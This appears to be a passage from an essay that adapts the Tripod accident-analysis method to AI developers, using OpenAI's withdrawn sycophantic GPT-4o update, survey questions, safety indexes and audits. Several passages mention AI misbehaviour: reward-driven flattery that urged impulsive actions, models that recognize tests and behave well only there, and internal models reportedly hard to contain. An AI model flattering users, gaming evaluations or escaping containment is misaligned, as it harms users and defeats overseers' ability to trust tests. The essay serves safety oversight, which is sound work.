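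Hopkins replies to Leveson that organizational factors are systemic factors, and Larouzee and Le Coze consider the model systemic because it includes senior decision-makers. Both replies are reasonable answers to the complaint that Reason blamed operators. They are weaker here because questioning more people does not help if none of them knows about the interaction.

Hudson's later views are partly consistent with this point. He distinguished three theories of accidents. In the first, causes follow one another in a straight line, and people are the problem. The second is the organizational model, in which small causes can have large effects. In the third, causes only change the probabilities of different outcomes. Hudson suggested that the first theory could catch 80% of accidents, the second 80% of the rest, and the third 80% of what then remained. The running totals are 80%, 96% and 99.2%.

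These percentages are assumed rather than measured. Even if they are right, they count accidents rather than deaths. Out of 1,000 accidents, the organizational model would leave 40 unexplained, and Hudson expected most of these to be the erratic ones that end in disaster. Tripod's developers had cared most about major accidents, so explaining 96% of accidents could be good for a company's injury record and still miss much of what they had wanted to prevent.

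Hudson also warned that an average can look safe even when it includes a dangerous area. On a platform with five crews, four ordinary crews might each score 0 on procedures while a very badly run one scores +3. The platform's average would be +0.6, within the normal range. Managers could find the badly run crew by looking at each crew's score separately, if enough people in each had answered.

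## Applying the method to AI developers

Nobody seems to have proposed using Tripod-Delta, or any other survey based on general failure types, at a company that develops AI, but some of the ideas behind it have reached the field. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the Swiss cheese model to AI companies and recommended a strong safety culture. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues come closer to Tripod in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In a footnote, they advise auditors to find out whether a company's culture actively looks for "latent pathogens" before these cause incidents. The term is almost Reason's own, and the footnote's stages of safety culture, from pathological to generative, closely resemble Hudson's.

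*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from the safety framework of the AI company xAI, which promises to survey its employees about their forecasts of AI progress, such as future test scores. The passage does not mention asking employees how xAI tests and releases its own models.

No source on AI sorts the causes of an incident by general failure type or proposes the employee questions suggested below, so applying Tripod to AI developers is an inference from its industrial use. The inference is reasonable because releasing a model, like drilling a well, depends on equipment, instructions, schedules and people who pass on what they know.

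*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a company cannot deploy safety culture as a tool, and that the elements of that culture do not reduce risk by predictable amounts. Tripod-Delta deals with narrower matters, and a company can replace an outdated test plan without changing its culture. But the second point still applies, because nobody knows how much a better test plan would reduce the risk.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

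In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

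OpenAI trains such models partly by having them write answers, rating the answers with several "reward signals", and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

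In Tripod Beta's terms, the incident consists of two trios, each with an agent, an object and an event. In the first, the new mix of rewards (agent) shifted GPT-4o (object) towards flattery (event). In the second, the flattering model (agent) exposed users (object) to harmful answers (event). Three barriers failed or were missing before the release. The facts in this table come from OpenAI, except where marked, but their sorting into categories is an inference.

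| | Main reward signal | Automated behaviour tests | Decision to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Staff added a reward from user feedback and combined it with other changes | Staff tested the update without a specific test for flattery | The company launched although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Precondition | Each change had looked beneficial on its own | The other behaviour tests generally looked good | Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and the testers' doubts were subjective |
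| Underlying cause | No rule required a check on how new rewards affected the main one (inferred) | Research on related problems had not become part of the launch process | The launch process did not formally treat general behaviour problems as a reason to stop |
| General failure type | Procedures | Organization | Procedures |

The second column could also go under communication or defences. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but someone needed to be responsible for turning that research into a launch test. Organization therefore seems to fit best, though another investigator could reasonably disagree.

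The expert testers were an incomplete barrier by the Energy Institute's standard because they detected a problem but could not stop the launch. OpenAI wrote that its launch-blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and that it had used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress. Monitoring after the release worked better and limited users' exposure to about five days.

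OpenAI was fairly candid and described the launch as "the wrong call", but it did not say whether there was a deadline, how long the testers had, or who made the decision. An investigator would need this information to judge whether incompatible goals or error-enforcing conditions played a part. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That suggests a conflict between pleasing users now and serving them well over time, but it does not show whether managers pressured staff.

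Hindsight may also make the testers' doubts look more important than they were. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers said most of these felt slightly off, their doubts about the April update gave little warning, but if they said so only about that update, ignoring them was a more serious mistake. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what testers said about each update.

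OpenAI promised to add a test for flattery, which mainly prevents the same problem from happening again. Reason would have called this tokenism if the company had stopped there. But OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the trial data look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Those changes could catch problems unrelated to flattery.

### Questions to ask before a release

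Employees could have reported some of these weaknesses in March 2025. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but no launch test specifically tracked it. Anyone who compared the Model Spec with the list of launch tests could have found this gap, and would probably have found others, without knowing which would cause trouble first.

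A Tripod-style survey would look for the general weakness. This table has one invented question for each general failure type. "AI agents" are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

| General failure type | Question for employees | Bad answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | In the past four weeks, did you drop a safety test because no computing capacity was free? | Yes | Computing schedule |
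| Design | Does the tool you use to start AI agents give them internet access unless you switch it off? | Yes | Default settings |
| Maintenance management | In the past four weeks, did a safety test fail to run because nobody had updated it for the current model? | Yes | Test logs |
| Procedures | Did the last release you worked on have a written list of results that would stop it? | No | Release plan |
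| Error-enforcing conditions | In the past four weeks, did you judge safety results after more than ten hours at work? | Yes | Times of entries |
| Housekeeping | In the past four weeks, did you find test results that did not show which version of the model they came from? | Yes | Results files |
| Incompatible goals | In the past four weeks, did anyone shorten a safety test you worked on to meet a release date? | Yes | Test plan and release calendar |
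| Organization | Do you know who can stop the next release? | No | Names given by colleagues |
| Communication | In the past three months, did you learn only after a release that a tester had had doubts about it? | Yes | Testers' notes |
| Training | Did you practise on a past case before you first reviewed safety results? | No | Training records |
| Defences | In the past three months, did your team rehearse withdrawing a model? | No | Records of rehearsals |

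People who know the job need to refine the questions, just as Tripod's developers relied on experienced drillers. For example, "shorten" should probably mean running fewer tests than the written plan required, since researchers may disagree about whether a test was shortened or made more efficient. The question on organization should also ask employees to name the person who can stop a release. If 40 employees all say they know who that is but name six different people, the company has a problem that would not show up in yes-or-no answers.

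Employees working on GPT-4o would probably have reported problems with procedures. They might have reported few problems with defences, since the company restored the earlier version within about a day. But it is easy to write questions that fit a case whose outcome is known. A fair test would require settling the questions first, collecting answers before many updates, and then checking which updates the companies had to withdraw.

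Suppose AI developers release 200 updates in a year and withdraw ten. If the survey scores did not predict withdrawals, there would still be about a 5% chance that eight or more of the ten came from the worse-scoring half. If updates in that half were three times as likely to be withdrawn, seven or eight of the ten would be expected to come from it. So a year of data from the whole industry would probably give only borderline evidence of even a large difference in risk.

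Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of failure, because a developer that monitors its models closely may withdraw more of them than one that misses problems. To compare developers fairly, independent researchers would have to apply the same tests to every developer's updates after release.

### What current assessments can see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public material up to June 3, 2026, and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

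One of the indicators covers whether employees feel safe reporting concerns. But the Future of Life Institute bases it on leaders' behaviour, evidence from third parties and past incidents, and sends its questionnaire to the company rather than to a sample of its staff. The institute can therefore learn that a company has a good reporting policy without learning whether employees feel safe using it.

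The questions about policy illustrate this limit. One question in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) is whether the company protects people who report concerns in good faith, and at least four companies answered yes. Staff at one of them might use the policy every month while staff at another have never heard of it. The institute looks beyond the policy when other evidence is public. In 2026 it rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

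Assessments of published documents reveal even less about daily work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because xAI promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its framework. The Future of Life Institute later gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, an area that includes whistleblowing. The two assessments used different criteria, so they do not contradict each other. But a written promise is weak evidence of how a company treats people who speak up, for the same reason that Cambon and colleagues wanted to score what is on paper separately from what is done in practice.

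The letter grades are also less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, and the range for a C+ appears to start at 2.3. If all the experts and areas counted equally, raising three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts agreed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several experts on the panel share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, even though customers can add their own controls. The raters' concerns don't make the grades wrong, but both points are reasons to read the evidence as well as the grades.

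Auditors could see more under a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal covers whole companies as well as models, and auditors would have access to governance records and would interview staff.

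Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. But a team that interviews 20 people at a company with thousands of employees may miss a group that shortens its tests. The auditors could use a survey to decide which departments to visit first.

Auditors may soon be able to apply the method to AI developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the US government and six companies about internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have now agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. There is no deadline for finishing the audits,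 and none of the commitments Stan lists mentions a survey of staff.

Most laws and bills start from documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments are coming to agree that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes companies' internal testing from the law (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could examine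 a released model but learn little about the work that produced it.

The SAFE AI Act, an American proposal, would bring the government closest to AI developers' daily work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act's discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, rely on independent organizations for verification. The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

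Evaluators who work in the building would notice things that never reach a published document, such as a model that arrives for testing two days before its release date. But their main job would be to test models, and employees may behave differently around them, as workers did around Shell's auditors. Most of the measures would also start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

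The GPT-4o case allows a rough comparison of the approaches. The last column gives a judgement about whether each approach, if it had existed in March 2025, would have revealed that no launch test measured flattery.

| Approach | Main evidence | Likely to reveal the missing test? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public material and companies' answers | Only if OpenAI had disclosed it |
| Ratings of safety frameworks | Published frameworks | No |
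| Audit as Brundage and colleagues propose | Internal records, tests and staff interviews | Yes, if auditors had compared the Model Spec with the launch tests |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's evaluations of models | Perhaps indirectly, by testing a model for flattery |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators' own tests inside the company | Perhaps, if they had asked about or tested for flattery |
| Tripod-style survey | Employees' answers about their work | Probably not this test, but perhaps the weak launch rules behind it |

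A survey would therefore be most useful as part of an audit. If it showed that launch rules were weak, auditors could compare the documents to find what was missing.

### Few companies and fast-changing work

Tripod-Delta scores an organization against others like it, but there are few leading AI developers to compare. With only nine in the reference group, moving up one place raises a developer's percentile by more than ten points. Standardized scores would also be unstable, because an estimate of the standard deviation from nine companies can easily be as low as half the true value or as high as one and a half times it. A developer whose procedures were really two standard deviations worse than average could then score anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.8 standard deviations worse.

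The comparison would also hide any weakness that all nine share, such as shortening safety tests before a release. For some questions, a fixed standard is a better comparison. A company could require written approval to cut any planned safety test, then count the exceptions.

Another possibility is to compare departments instead of companies. Nine developers with ten comparable departments each would provide a reference group of 90. The developers would have to give their answers to a neutral body, because the answers would reveal release schedules and unpublished work. Departments within one company could still be very similar. The Dutch hospital results also suggest that teams of eight or ten people would be too small for reliable scores.

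In a small team, individual answers matter more than the average. One engineer may be right that a colleague cut a test from 1,000 runs to 200 even if seven others did not notice, and auditors can check the test plan. Being able to check answers is a strong reason to ask factual questions at AI companies, where many actions leave a digital record.

The work also changes quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an annual survey could have described a launch process that was already out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest.

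A staff survey could follow the same pattern. Employees might answer the full 220 questions once a year and 22 questions, two for each type, before each major release. The short version would take five or six minutes. It could not produce a reliable profile, but it could reveal skipped tests while there was still time to run them.

New tools and methods would also make questions obsolete. A question about this year's testing software might be useless next year, before enough companies had answered it to establish a normal result. Questions about deadlines, unclear responsibilities and ignored doubts should last longer, since they would also have applied to a drilling rig in 1990.

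### Coached answers and frightened staff

Managers would be more tempted to coach their staff on their survey answers if a regulator or the public used the scores. Shell's managers had bought Tripod-Delta to find their own problems, but an AI company might face a delayed release or a worse reputation if its staff answered honestly.

Auditors could catch some false answers by checking a sample against records. If 10% of the answers were false and contradicted by the records, auditors who checked 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. They should choose the sample themselves and get the records directly. They would still miss some false answers, for instance if staff had agreed to record that a shortened test had been the plan all along.

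Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that standard criteria can turn into box-ticking. They also warn about auditors who depend on their clients. The energy company Enron, for example, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A firm that ran the staff survey and then sold the company a programme to improve its scores would have a similar conflict of interest.

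Employees may also stay silent without any coaching because they fear for their jobs. The Associated Press reported on such a dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

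All three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

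Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the evidence from the investigation. But for a survey, the remaining employees' beliefs matter most. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, a researcher may now hesitate to describe a cancelled test to an outside auditor, because the description could contain sensitive information. The company would need to state in writing that employees may answer the survey, and who may see their answers. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditing done in good faith, and lawmakers could extend it to employees who answer auditors' questions.

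Fear does not always prevent honest answers. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who represented the American aviation regulator in certifying aircraft. In these surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Those 29% were willing to report their fear in a survey, but an unknown number of others may have hidden theirs.

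Survey researchers can also use a coin toss to protect people who answer a sensitive question. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin. But if 120 of 200 employees answer "yes", about 100 of those answers come from the coin, and the other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully. An estimated 20% of the staff have therefore seen the problem.

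This protection makes the results less precise. With 200 employees, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%, and with a team of 20 the result would be almost useless. Employees also could not explain their answers, since an explanation would reveal which ones were truthful. Auditors could use the method to learn that a problem is common, but they would have to find the details some other way.

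Some employees have already taken their doubts to reporters. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

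"Many" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and the report does not establish how many of them work with these models. A survey could provide both numbers. Its questions could also cover events that auditors can check, such as "In the past four weeks, did a model you tested gain access to a system it was not supposed to reach?", rather than opinions about whether a model is safe to release.

### What employees cannot report

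Staff can describe how they test a model without necessarily knowing what it will do. An OpenAI employee could have reported the missing test for flattery, but someone would have had to try this particular combination of rewards and look for the effect to know that it would produce so much flattery. This is close to Leveson's case of parts that each work correctly but cause an accident together.

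A survey would also miss a dangerous ability nobody has tested for, a security flaw nobody has found, or a harmful habit that appears only after weeks of conversation with one user. It would miss a model that behaves well in tests because it has learned to recognize them. The pressure in a pipe is the same whether or not an inspector is watching, so an oil company can trust a pressure gauge in a way that an AI developer cannot always trust a good test result, even from a carefully run test.

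Employees may see less of the work as AI agents do more of it. If an agent runs 500 tests overnight and writes a summary, the engineer who reads it may not know that 40 tests crashed. If asked, the engineer would honestly answer that nobody had shortened the tests. Auditors would need the agent's logs, and someone would have to check that these were complete.

Finding such weaknesses requires testing the models, studying how they work inside, and monitoring them after release. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Relying on real-world use may be acceptable for flattery, which the company noticed within days and could reverse, but not for a model that could do serious damage on its first day. Managers could at least use a survey to learn whether the people testing that model had enough time, computing capacity and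 authority.
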